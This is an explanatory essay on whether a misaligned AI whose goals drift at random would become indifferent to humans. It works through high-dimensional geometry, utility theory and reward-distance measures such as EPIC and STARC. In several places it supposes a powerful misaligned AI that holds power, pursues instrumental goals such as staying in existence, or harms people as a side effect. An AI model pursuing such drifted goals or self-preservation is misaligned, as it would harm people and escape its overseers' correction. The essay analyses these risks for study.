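# Do drifting AI goals become indifferent to humans? The argument from near-perpendicular directions in high-dimensional space

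## The argument in outline

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers did not intend, and they call changes in its ends over time value drift. Suppose that a misaligned AI held power over the world and that its goals kept changing at random. Those goals might come to favour humans, oppose them or ignore them. One argument that they would ignore humans relies on the geometric fact that, in a space with a great many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. If a goal is a direction in such a space, a goal that wanders at random should end up nearly perpendicular to human values, and the AI should be indifferent to humans.

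The argument has no standard statement. It appears mainly in forum remarks of a sentence or two, often in discussions about something else, and nobody seems to have published a full version that lists its assumptions. These short versions make it easy to miss how many separate claims the argument depends on.

### Goals as arrows

Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest utility functions are weighted sums. Suppose a toy world has only two features that anyone could care about, people's health and the extent of wilderness, each measured as a change from today. A goal is then a pair of weights, and the agent scores an outcome by multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results. If human values put a weight of 4 on health and 3 on wilderness, an outcome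 with one more unit of each scores 4 + 3 = 7.

A list of numbers such as (4, 3) is a vector. On graph paper it is an arrow that runs four squares to the right and three up, and by Pythagoras its length is 5. The number of entries in the list is the dimension of the space. A vector describing a world with ten thousand features would need ten thousand entries, and although nobody can draw that arrow, its length is calculated the same way.

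Doubling both weights to (8, 6) doubles every score but alters no choice, because the ranking of outcomes stays as it was. For this purpose the length of the arrow does not matter, and what remains is the goal direction. To compare two goal directions, multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives the dot product, then divide by the lengths of both arrows. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1. Here are four possible AI goals set against human values of (4, 3):

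| AI's weights (health, wilderness) | Dot product | Cosine | Relation to human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 50 | 1 | same direction |
| (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 | close agreement |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 0 | perpendicular |
| (−4, −3) | −25 | −1 | opposite |

An AI with the weights in the last row is hostile in a strict sense, because it has human values with the sign reversed. Mathematicians also call perpendicular arrows orthogonal, a term that causes confusion later.

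### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A goal is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its cosine with the direction of human values measures how far the two agree.
2. Drift makes an AI's goal direction random.
3. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so its cosine with human values is close to 0.
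4. A cosine close to 0 means that the AI is indifferent to humans.

Therefore an AI whose goals have drifted for long enough is almost certainly indifferent to humans.

The four premises together imply the conclusion, but only Premise 3 is a theorem, and it depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the cosine between a random arrow and (4, 3) is between −0.1 and 0.1 only about 6% of the time. In ten thousand dimensions, the cosine between a random arrow and a fixed one is practically always in that range, because its typical size shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

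Premise 1 is a modelling choice. It represents goals as weighted sums, or something close to them, and human values as a single arrow, although people disagree with each other. Premise 2 is a strong factual claim about how AI systems change. It requires drift to be random in the sense that it favours no direction over any other. Drift can be unpredictable without being random in this sense, just as a leaf on a river moves unpredictably but still ends up downstream.

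Premise 4 infers indifference from a near-zero cosine, which people who work with machine learning may find natural. Language models represent words as long vectors, and *Why are two random vectors near orthogonal in high dimensions?*, an online tutorial, gives the usual reading that vectors pointing the same way are similar in meaning, opposite ones are dissimilar, and nearly perpendicular ones are unrelated. In the toy world, however, a goal can be perpendicular to human values without being indifferent to what humans value. The AI with weights (3, −4) has a cosine of exactly 0 with human values, yet it cares about health almost as much as humans do and treats wilderness as bad. Its agreement with humans on one feature cancels its disagreement on the other. It is strictly indifferent only to changes that add or remove health and wilderness in the proportion four to three. If humans cared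 about health alone, with weights (1, 0), a perpendicular goal would be (0, 1) or (0, −1), and either would ignore everything that humans value.

### Reassurance and warning

People use the argument in two opposite ways. One is to reassure those who fear that a powerful AI might torture people or deliberately fill the future with suffering. A random direction is as likely to have a cosine of 0.5 with human values as a cosine of −0.5, and in a space of many dimensions the probability of either is negligible. Deliberate cruelty requires a goal that tracks human values closely but inverts them, and aimless drift would almost never produce one. Such a goal might instead come from a programming error that flipped a sign.

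The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that a drifting AI would turn out kind, because kindness also requires a goal that tracks human values closely.

Some published arguments develop similar warnings more fully, but do not rely on angles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a fear he finds in the AI risk literature, that intense optimisation for slightly wrong values would drive the universe in some "ultimately orthogonal and as-good-as-random direction". Two utility functions can agree well over ordinary outcomes but diverge over the far larger range that an extreme optimiser searches. The best outcome by the wrong function would then be no better, by the right one, than an outcome drawn at random. Carlsmith does not regard this as airtight. He points out that nothing in the reasoning limits how small a difference is enough, so it would seem to count equally against most humans' values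 as judged by other humans. In this argument, the AI's goal can start close to human values and never move, because "orthogonal" describes the resulting state of the world, not the goal.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* bases its warning on how AI systems are trained. A sufficiently capable system would seek high reward during training whatever its goals, because doing well would serve almost any goal. Reward would then select for capability and leave the goals to chance. If so, the goals are random from the start and drift adds nothing. Even if correct, neither of these arguments is evidence for Premise 2.

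### "Neither hates you, nor loves you"

Even if the argument is sound, its reassurance is limited to cruelty. An AI could still kill or ruin people as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, described this danger much earlier. In the most familiar wording of his remark, the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", yet it could find another use for the atoms in your body.

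The sentence comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which existed in draft by August 2006. The wording is slightly different in the printed version (Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008, p. 333), where the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you". The surrounding passage is about an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky argues that such a rearrangement kills people unless the AI considers the effect on them when it chooses.

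The remark and the geometric argument both describe an AI that is neither for humans nor against them, but they have almost nothing else in common. Yudkowsky did not derive the indifference from random directions, and the passage does not involve drift. He starts from indifference and makes a claim about its consequences. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) later replied to a list of statements that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny, and that list puts the point about atoms under "instrumental convergence". *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines this as the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, because those help with almost any goal. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, could use the atoms in a human body as raw material.

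Yudkowsky has kept to this view. According to the news site ForkLog, he argued on a podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you will generally destroy you, either on purpose or as a side effect. *But why would the AI kill us*, a forum post, discusses why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would not simply leave people alone. The first reason it gives is that living things store energy, which would be useful for nearly any project.

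An AI is *indifferent in aim* if it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. It is *harmful in effect* if it leaves humans worse off, whatever its aim. An AI can be both, like a builder who drains a pond with no concern for the frogs living in it.

The cosine compares an AI's aims with human aims, but the AI's effect on humans also depends on what it can do. If the AI with weights (3, −4) can only clear five units of wilderness, it clears them because this raises its own score by 20. The human score falls by 15. If it can only add five units of health, its score rises by 15 and the human score rises by 20. The cosine is 0 in both cases. The AI would leave the human score unchanged if it could move the world equally far in any direction. It would then move the world in the direction of its own weights, and the gain in health, worth 12 to humans, would offset a loss of wilderness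 worth 12. The reassuring use of the argument seems to assume something like this, which requires an unusual freedom of choice.

### The other orthogonality

People often confuse the geometric argument with the orthogonality thesis, a better-known claim that Bostrom set out in the same 2012 paper. According to that thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent, subject to some weak constraints (a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal).

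The right angle in that picture lies between intelligence and goals. In the geometric argument it lies between one goal and another.

The two are also different kinds of claim. The thesis is about which goals are possible, and it does not assign a probability to any of them. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Yudkowsky is more explicit in *Orthogonality Thesis*, where he writes that the claim has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that" and covers the whole space of designs, which includes nice AIs as well as paperclip makers. *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that intelligence and ultimate wants "vary separately", and treats which wants are easy or hard to produce in an AI as a further question.

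The confusion probably comes partly from statistics, where "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated". Someone who reads the thesis in that sense will think we can't infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence. They may then treat the goals as a random draw from everything conceivable, and conclude that they must be nearly perpendicular to ours. Each step adds a new claim. Bostrom, for example, does not treat all goals as equally likely, since he judges in the 2012 paper that goals like sand-counting would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Everyday usage adds to the confusion. *But why would the AI kill us* describes goals as "orthogonal to ours", meaning unrelated, and a little later recommends "the orthogonality thesis" as a search term.

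The orthogonality thesis and the conclusion of the geometric argument can each be true without the other. Suppose that every AI ever built keeps a cosine of 0.9 with human values for as long as it runs. No drifting AI would become indifferent, but the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because other designs would remain possible. Now suppose that a law of nature confined all superintelligent minds to a dozen goals, each perpendicular to human values. Every superintelligence would then have a cosine of 0 with human values, which matches the geometric argument's conclusion, but the orthogonality thesis would be false.

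If the thesis is true, intelligence does not by itself force a mind back towards human values. This removes only one possible obstacle to Premise 2, because training data, developers' corrections and competition between systems could still pull a drifting goal in a particular direction.

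## Why random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular

Premise 3 is a theorem about directions picked at random, with every direction equally likely. Directions picked this way are called isotropic. The length of a goal's arrow does not affect choices, so we can rescale every arrow to length 1 and start them all from the same point. The tips of all possible arrows then form a circle in two dimensions and an ordinary sphere in three. In n dimensions, the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre is also called a sphere. Picking a random direction means picking a point on this sphere so that regions of equal area are equally likely to contain it.

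### The typical cosine is 1/√n

The random arrow has length 1, so by Pythagoras the squares of its entries x₁, x₂, …, xₙ add up to 1. No axis is special, so every squared entry has the same average. These n averages also add up to 1, so each is 1/n. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the same symmetry argument.

We can rotate the axes so that the first one points along any fixed direction h, such as the direction of human values. This changes no angles and leaves the sphere as it was. In the new coordinates h is (1, 0, …, 0), so its cosine with the random arrow is the arrow's first entry, x₁. That entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is 0. Its square averages 1/n, so its standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a random number typically is from its average) is 1/√n. In ten thousand dimensions this is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle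 about half a degree from 90°.

The proof requires only that h was chosen without looking at the random arrow. The other conditions are all on the random arrow, and they are easy to break by accident. For example, drawing each entry evenly between −1 and 1 and then rescaling the arrow to length 1 favours the diagonals, because a cube extends further at its corners than at the middle of its faces. The textbook recommends drawing each entry from the same bell curve centred on 0, which makes every direction equally likely after rescaling. The 1/√n rule still holds for the first method, because swapping two entries or flipping the sign of one leaves the odds unchanged, but other kinds of unevenness can break the rule.

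### How the chances fall away from zero

To find the chance of each possible cosine, cut the sphere into thin slices at right angles to h. Every arrow in the slice at height x has cosine x with h. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) works out the area of a slice from two factors. The slice is itself a sphere with one dimension fewer and radius √(1 − x²), so it shrinks towards the poles. The surface also slopes more near the poles, which makes a slice of given thickness cover a wider band. Multiplying the two factors gives a density proportional to

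(1 − x²)^((n−3)/2).

In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to Archimedes' result that slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal curved surface area. In a hundred dimensions the exponent is 48.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.5 is less than a millionth of the density at 0.

For large n, the curve is close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the distribution of angles is already very close to a bell curve in five dimensions. They present their results as a precise version of the old folklore that random vectors in many dimensions are "almost always nearly orthogonal".

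A simple upper limit on the chance of a large cosine needs no calculus. Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, obtains it by comparing volumes. The directions whose cosine with h is at least ε form a cap on the sphere, centred on the tip of h. The cap's share of the surface equals the share of the solid ball that lies in the cone joining the cap to the centre. This cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²), at least for ε up to about 0.7. Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so the smaller ball has (1 − ε²)^(n/2) times the volume of the full one, and this is at most e^(−nε²/2). A cap of the same size surrounds the direction opposite to h. Together they give

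P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/2),

which also holds for larger ε. The number of dimensions appears in the exponent, so adding dimensions shrinks the limit extremely fast. The limit is loose when n is small. For ε = 0.1 it is above 1, and so tells us nothing, until n reaches 139. In ten thousand dimensions it is about thirty times the exact chance, but both are minute.

The exact density gives these figures:

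| Dimensions (n) | Typical cosine (1/√n) | 95% of angles lie between | Chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 | Chance of a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° and 162° | 90% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 53° and 127° | 77% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 79° and 101° | 32% | 5 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 88.9° and 91.1° | about 10⁻²³ | under 10⁻⁶²⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89.9° and 90.1° | about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁸⁵ | under 10⁻⁶²⁴⁷² |

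Even when many directions are drawn at random, they are usually all nearly perpendicular to a given fixed direction. Among a million independent random directions in ten thousand dimensions, the largest cosine with the fixed direction, ignoring sign, is typically only about 0.05.

### Never exactly perpendicular, and no favoured sign

Two random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the probability that they are exactly perpendicular is zero, because a cosine of exactly 0 is one point on a continuous scale. Even in a million dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a thousand has a cosine within a millionth of 0. A random goal therefore almost certainly leans slightly towards or against human values, though so slight a lean may not matter in practice.

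A random arrow is as likely to lean toward h as away from it. Every arrow on the sphere has an opposite that is equally likely to be drawn, and its cosine with h is the same size with the opposite sign. Strong agreement is therefore exactly as rare as equally strong opposition, in any number of dimensions, and the last column of the table also gives the chance of a cosine of −0.5 or less. Cai and colleagues found the same balance in simulations that drew batches of 50 random vectors in 2, 3 and 30 dimensions. Within a batch, the smallest and largest angles between any two vectors added up to roughly 180°, so the strongest agreement was about as strong as the strongest opposition.

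### Concentration of measure

The theorem is a case of a more general principle called concentration of measure. A quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables, but not much on any one of them, is nearly constant. The average of many coin flips is one example, and the cosine with h is another.

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Paul Lévy, who studied areas on high-dimensional spheres. If a region covers half of such a sphere, widening it by a small margin makes it cover nearly the whole sphere. Of all such regions, a hemisphere gains the least area. When the hemisphere around h and the opposite hemisphere are both widened, nearly every point lies in both. Nearly every point is therefore close to the boundary between the original hemispheres, where directions are perpendicular to h. In the early 1970s Vitali Milman developed Lévy's idea into a general method in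 geometry.

Because h was chosen arbitrarily, nearly all of the sphere lies close to the "equator" of any given direction, not just that of h. This can seem paradoxical because in three dimensions the regions near different equators overlap only in small patches. In ten thousand dimensions, a point can be close to a vast number of equators at once because it has only a small component along each of the corresponding directions.

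### When some directions vary more than others

AI researchers already use near-perpendicularity in experiments. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect substitute for its intended goal. A reward function defines a learning agent's goal by giving a number to each situation or action. To get pairs of reward functions at many different angles, they drew two at random, relied on the pair being approximately perpendicular, and blended one into the other in steps.

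In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, a reward function has one entry for every combination of a state and an action, but the agent's possible behaviours vary in fewer dimensions than that. With two states and two actions, there are four entries but only two dimensions. The researchers therefore measure angles after discarding the parts of a reward function that cannot affect how it ranks behaviours.

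The other problem is that the reward vectors don't average to zero. Most rewards are drawn from between −1 and 0, and two long lists of numbers drawn evenly from that range have a cosine of about 0.75, because every product of matching entries is positive. The method also sets a random share of entries to zero, which lowers the cosine, and the discarding step should remove much of the remaining similarity. But in general, random vectors are nearly perpendicular only if their average is close to zero.

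A random vector that averages zero can still vary much more in some directions than in others. Its covariance matrix, Σ, is a square table that records how much each of the vector's entries varies and how each pair of entries varies together. The variance along a direction h is hᵀΣh, the average squared size of the vector's component in that direction. The total variance is tr Σ, the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which equals the vector's average squared length.

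The squared cosine is the squared component along h divided by the squared length. Replacing both by their averages gives

typical cosine with h ≈ √(hᵀΣh / tr Σ).

The typical cosine between the vector and h is the square root of the share of variance that lies along h. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, each has a share of 1/n, so the typical cosine is 1/√n. If 1% of the variance lies along h, the typical cosine is about 0.1, the same as for equal spread in a hundred dimensions, however many coordinates the vector has.

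Suppose a random vector has a million dimensions, with half of its variance along h and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 999,999 directions. The formula gives a typical cosine with h of √0.5, or about 0.7, compared with 0.001 if the variance were spread equally over all the dimensions. If the component along h always has the same size and only its sign changes, nearly every draw has a cosine close to 0.7 or −0.7. If the component follows a bell curve, it is often small, and the typical cosine (the square root of the average square) falls to 0.59. About 28% of draws still have a cosine of 0.5 or more, and another 28% have one of −0.5 or less. Positive and negative cosines remain equally likely, but strongly negative ones are now common, whereas with equal spread they would almost never occur.

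Unequal spread can also reduce the cosine. If a vector that averages zero has no variance along h, it is always exactly perpendicular to h. The shares of variance along any n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and a large share along one axis leaves less for the rest. If h had no connection with the directions of large variance, 1/√n would still be the best guess for the typical size of the cosine. For Premise 3 to fail badly in practice, AI goals would have to vary mostly in directions that bear on human values.

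### Effective dimension

A related question is how closely two AIs would agree with each other if their goals had drifted independently. Here neither direction is fixed. Ma and Li (2026), in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, give the answer in a paper on quantum computing, though the mathematics applies to any random vectors. If two independent draws have the same covariance Σ and average zero, then

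average squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1 / effective dimension,

where the effective dimension is (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The formula is simpler along axes where the entries vary independently. If the shares of variance along those axes are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the effective dimension is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal shares give an effective dimension of 10, and a single share of 100% gives 1. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure market concentration. The effective dimension works as a soft count of directions because, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains, making one of several equal variances slightly smaller lowers the count by less than 1. Researchers also call it the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers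 are, traces it to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean.

The shape of the spread can matter far more than the number of coordinates. Here are six ways to divide the variance among a million directions:

| How the variance is spread | Effective dimension | Typical cosine of two draws | Typical cosine with the direction of largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One direction has 1,000 times the variance of each other one | 501,000 | 0.0014 | 0.03 |
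| Equally over 1,000 directions, none elsewhere | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The second direction has 1/2 the variance of the first, the third 1/3, and so on | 126 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Half in one direction, the rest equally | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Each direction has half the variance of the one before | 3 | 0.58 | 0.7 |

The formulas overstate the cosines in the last two rows because they are accurate only when the vector's length hardly changes from one draw to the next. Ma and Li state this condition, which fails when one direction dominates. For bell-curve draws in the fifth row, the typical cosine of two draws is about 0.34, rather than the formula's 0.5.

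Moderate differences in variance between directions still leave the effective dimension large. Ma and Li show that in n dimensions, if the largest variance is at most κ times the smallest, the effective dimension is at least n/κ. With a million dimensions and κ = 10, it is at least 100,000.

Other definitions of effective dimension can give very different numbers. One, due to Roy and Vetterli, uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this version is never smaller than the participation ratio, and describes the two as giving similar results. But in the fifth row of the table, the entropy version gives about 2,000 and the participation ratio gives 4. The entropy version gives more weight to the many directions with tiny variances, which contribute almost nothing to the cosine.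 The participation ratio is therefore the right measure for this argument, including for estimating the effective dimension of changes in real AI models. An estimate from a few examples can be too low, however, because the participation ratio of a sample can never exceed the number of examples in it.

Even a correct effective dimension describes only how closely two typical draws align. In the second row of the table, the effective dimension is about half a million, and two draws are almost as close to perpendicular as under equal spread. But a draw's typical cosine with the one favoured direction is about thirty times as large as it would be under equal spread. Applying Premise 3 to human values therefore requires knowing the share of variance along the direction of human values.

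## In what sense a goal is a vector

In the toy world of health and wilderness, a goal was a weighted sum of two features. Few real goals have this form. Someone might value wilderness only while people are healthy enough to walk in it, and no fixed pair of weights can express that. But Premise 1 has a better defence than the toy world suggests. We can represent a goal as a vector without making it a weighted sum of features, by listing whole outcomes and giving each one a number.

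### Utilities on a sphere

The theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each outcome on a fixed list. Their theorem applies if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
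- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- The Archimedean condition: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B, provided the chance of C is small enough.

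Every agent that meets these conditions acts as if it had a list of utilities, one per outcome, and always chose the lottery with the higher average utility. That average is the dot product of the probabilities and the utilities. This holds however complicated the outcomes are. For example, "healthy people and a large wilderness" can be a single outcome with any utility.

Scaling the utilities changes no choice, as with the weights in the toy world, and neither does adding the same constant to each. The lists (6, 2, 1) and (13, 5, 3) describe the same preferences, since doubling the first and adding 1 to each entry gives the second. Subtracting each list's average and rescaling the result to length 1 turns both into (0.80, −0.27, −0.53).

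Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) describe the resulting shape in *Geometry on the Utility Space*. A list of n utilities has n dimensions. Subtracting the average removes one and fixing the length removes another, which leaves a sphere of dimension n − 2. With three outcomes, it is a circle. The point opposite a goal reverses all its preferences but keeps their relative strengths, so it represents hostility in the strict sense. A completely indifferent agent gives every outcome the same utility, so subtracting the average leaves a list of zeros. That list has no direction, so Durand and colleagues have to exclude it. A random point on the sphere therefore always represents an agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

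Distance on such a surface can be measured in many ways, but Durand and colleagues prove that for four or more outcomes, only the ordinary round geometry meets two natural requirements. The first is that it treats all outcomes alike. The second is that any preference two people share holds all along the shortest path between their goals. This geometry gives us the cosine, which after the subtraction equals the correlation between the two lists of utilities. It also defines what it means for every goal to be equally likely, so the theorem about random directions applies, with a typical cosine of 1/√(n−1).

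This is about as good a foundation as Premise 1 could have, but it depends on treating all outcomes alike. Durand and colleagues wanted a neutral reference point for voting theory, not a model of real preferences, and they note that anyone who knows more about the options should use that knowledge.

### Rewards and behaviour

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, also uses a dot product. The agent moves between states by taking actions, and a policy is its rule for choosing them. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. Karwowski and colleagues use the standard occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted in the same way. A policy's expected return is the dot product of this list and the reward function. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a robot's discounted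 steps add up to 10, and it spends 7 of them sweeping and 3 charging. If sweeping has a reward of 2 and charging has a reward of −1, the expected return is 7 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 11. This calculation works for any behaviour, provided the state records everything the reward depends on.

Reward functions can look very different and still define the same goal. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, for example, leaves the goal unchanged. So does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving. In the long run, only the potential of the starting state remains, which doesn't depend on the policy.

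This makes the raw cosine between two reward functions unreliable. Adding the same very large shaping term to a reward and to its negative brings the cosine between them close to 1, even though the two goals are still opposite.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores such changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces the reward for each move with

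R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s by some particular action, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by just as much. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for the same goal, 0.71 for uncorrelated goals and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward.

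*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) found that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when they rank every policy identically. One reason is that EPIC is affected by another change that preserves the ranking. When an action's outcome depends partly on chance, reward can shift between the possible outcomes as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by this kind of shift, potential shaping and scaling. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are unaffected by all three. Each uses a linear map to discard the parts of a reward that shaping and shifting can alter, divides what is left by its size and measures the distance between the results.

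The removal can shrink the space far more than in the earlier example with two states and two actions. Skalse and colleagues ran tests in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A reward function in these environments has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions affect how it ranks policies. If rewards vary equally in all directions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.1, compared with 0.016 if all 4,096 dimensions mattered.

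### What the distance guarantees

The main results about STARC concern worst-case loss. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π according to reward R₁, let range₁ be the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can get from R₁, and let d be the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂. Now suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for each environment there is a positive constant U such that every switch of this kind satisfies

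J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d.

There is also a positive constant L such that at least one switch of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d.

A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The angle between the two rewards, after projection onto what the agent's policies can bring about, also agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so angles between goals can be taken literally in this setting.

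The lower bound weakens the reassuring use of the argument, because it shows that a large angle between rewards doesn't guarantee safety. With the usual measure of length, perpendicular rewards are √2 apart, a large distance when the maximum is 2. If R₁ represents human values and the AI's reward is perpendicular to it, then some switch that doesn't lower the AI's reward would make humans lose at least a fixed share of everything at stake. The theorem doesn't imply that the AI would make that switch, and L could be tiny in a large environment.

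Skalse and colleagues also tried the distance on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. They compared the standard reward with four others. In this table, the cosine in the last column is the one that would produce the estimated distance:

| Reward compared with the standard one | True distance | Estimated distance | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, with potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
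| A second, less important target added | not known | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random | about 1.41 if perpendicular | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are inaccurate. An equivalent reward should be at distance 0, but the estimate puts it nearly halfway along the scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the method adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the distance. That would not explain why the estimate for the negated reward is too small. Both estimates are off in the direction of 1.41. Independent noise in the two rewards would probably cause this, because noise in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to everything. The estimate of 1.38 for the random reward fits the theory, but pure noise would have given much the same result. The random reward was also generated from only about 25 random numbers,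 so this was hardly a test of thousands of dimensions.

### The angle depends on how outcomes are weighted

A correlation is an average over outcomes, so it depends on how much each outcome counts. Suppose that humans care only whether people are healthy and an AI cares only whether there are many factories. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Human utility (h) | AI utility (a) | Equal weights | Health and factories go together | Factories make people ill |
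|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, many factories | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Healthy, few factories | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ill, many factories | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ill, few factories | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Correlation of h and a | | | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

In each column, the correlation is the total weight of the outcomes on which the two goals agree minus the total weight of those on which they disagree. The same AI is perpendicular to human values in the first column, fairly well aligned in the second and fairly hostile in the third, although neither goal has changed. More extreme weights would bring the correlation as close to 1 or −1 as we like.

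Equal weights depend on how someone drew up the list of outcomes, so they aren't a neutral choice. Suppose we describe the first and last outcomes in more detail, splitting each into four versions. If all ten entries on the new list count equally, the original four outcomes have weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the correlation is 0.6. No level of detail is obviously the correct one for describing the future of the world.

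Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, that shows the same problem in a working system. An agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. When the researchers weighted moves by how often a randomly acting agent made them, the EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward was 0.017. The distance was 0.00005 when they used an expert's moves, and 0.40 when they used a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often. Only the mixture gave a useful distance, because agents trained on Mirage did very badly, with an average true return of −30.4 against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

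EPIC's averages can also go badly wrong when most moves are missing from the sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid of 100 cells. There are at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one cell to another, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will make fewer than 400 of them. STARC avoids some of this problem but needs estimates of long-run value, which take a lot of computation in large environments. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both distances and DARD, a variant of EPIC that takes account of how the environment works.

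Unequal weights lower the effective dimension, just as unequal variance does. Suppose that an AI's utilities for a million outcomes are independent random numbers, and that human utilities are all of similar size. If ten of the outcomes carry half the total weight, the typical correlation is about 0.16, compared with 0.001 if all the weights are equal. If a few future outcomes matter far more than the rest, perhaps including human extinction, the total number of outcomes is a poor guide to the typical correlation.

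### Absolute rules and missing preferences

Some goals cannot be represented as points on the sphere. For example, an agent that will never accept any chance of killing someone, whatever it might gain, violates the Archimedean condition. If killing had a finite negative utility, however large, the agent would accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for a little more wilderness.

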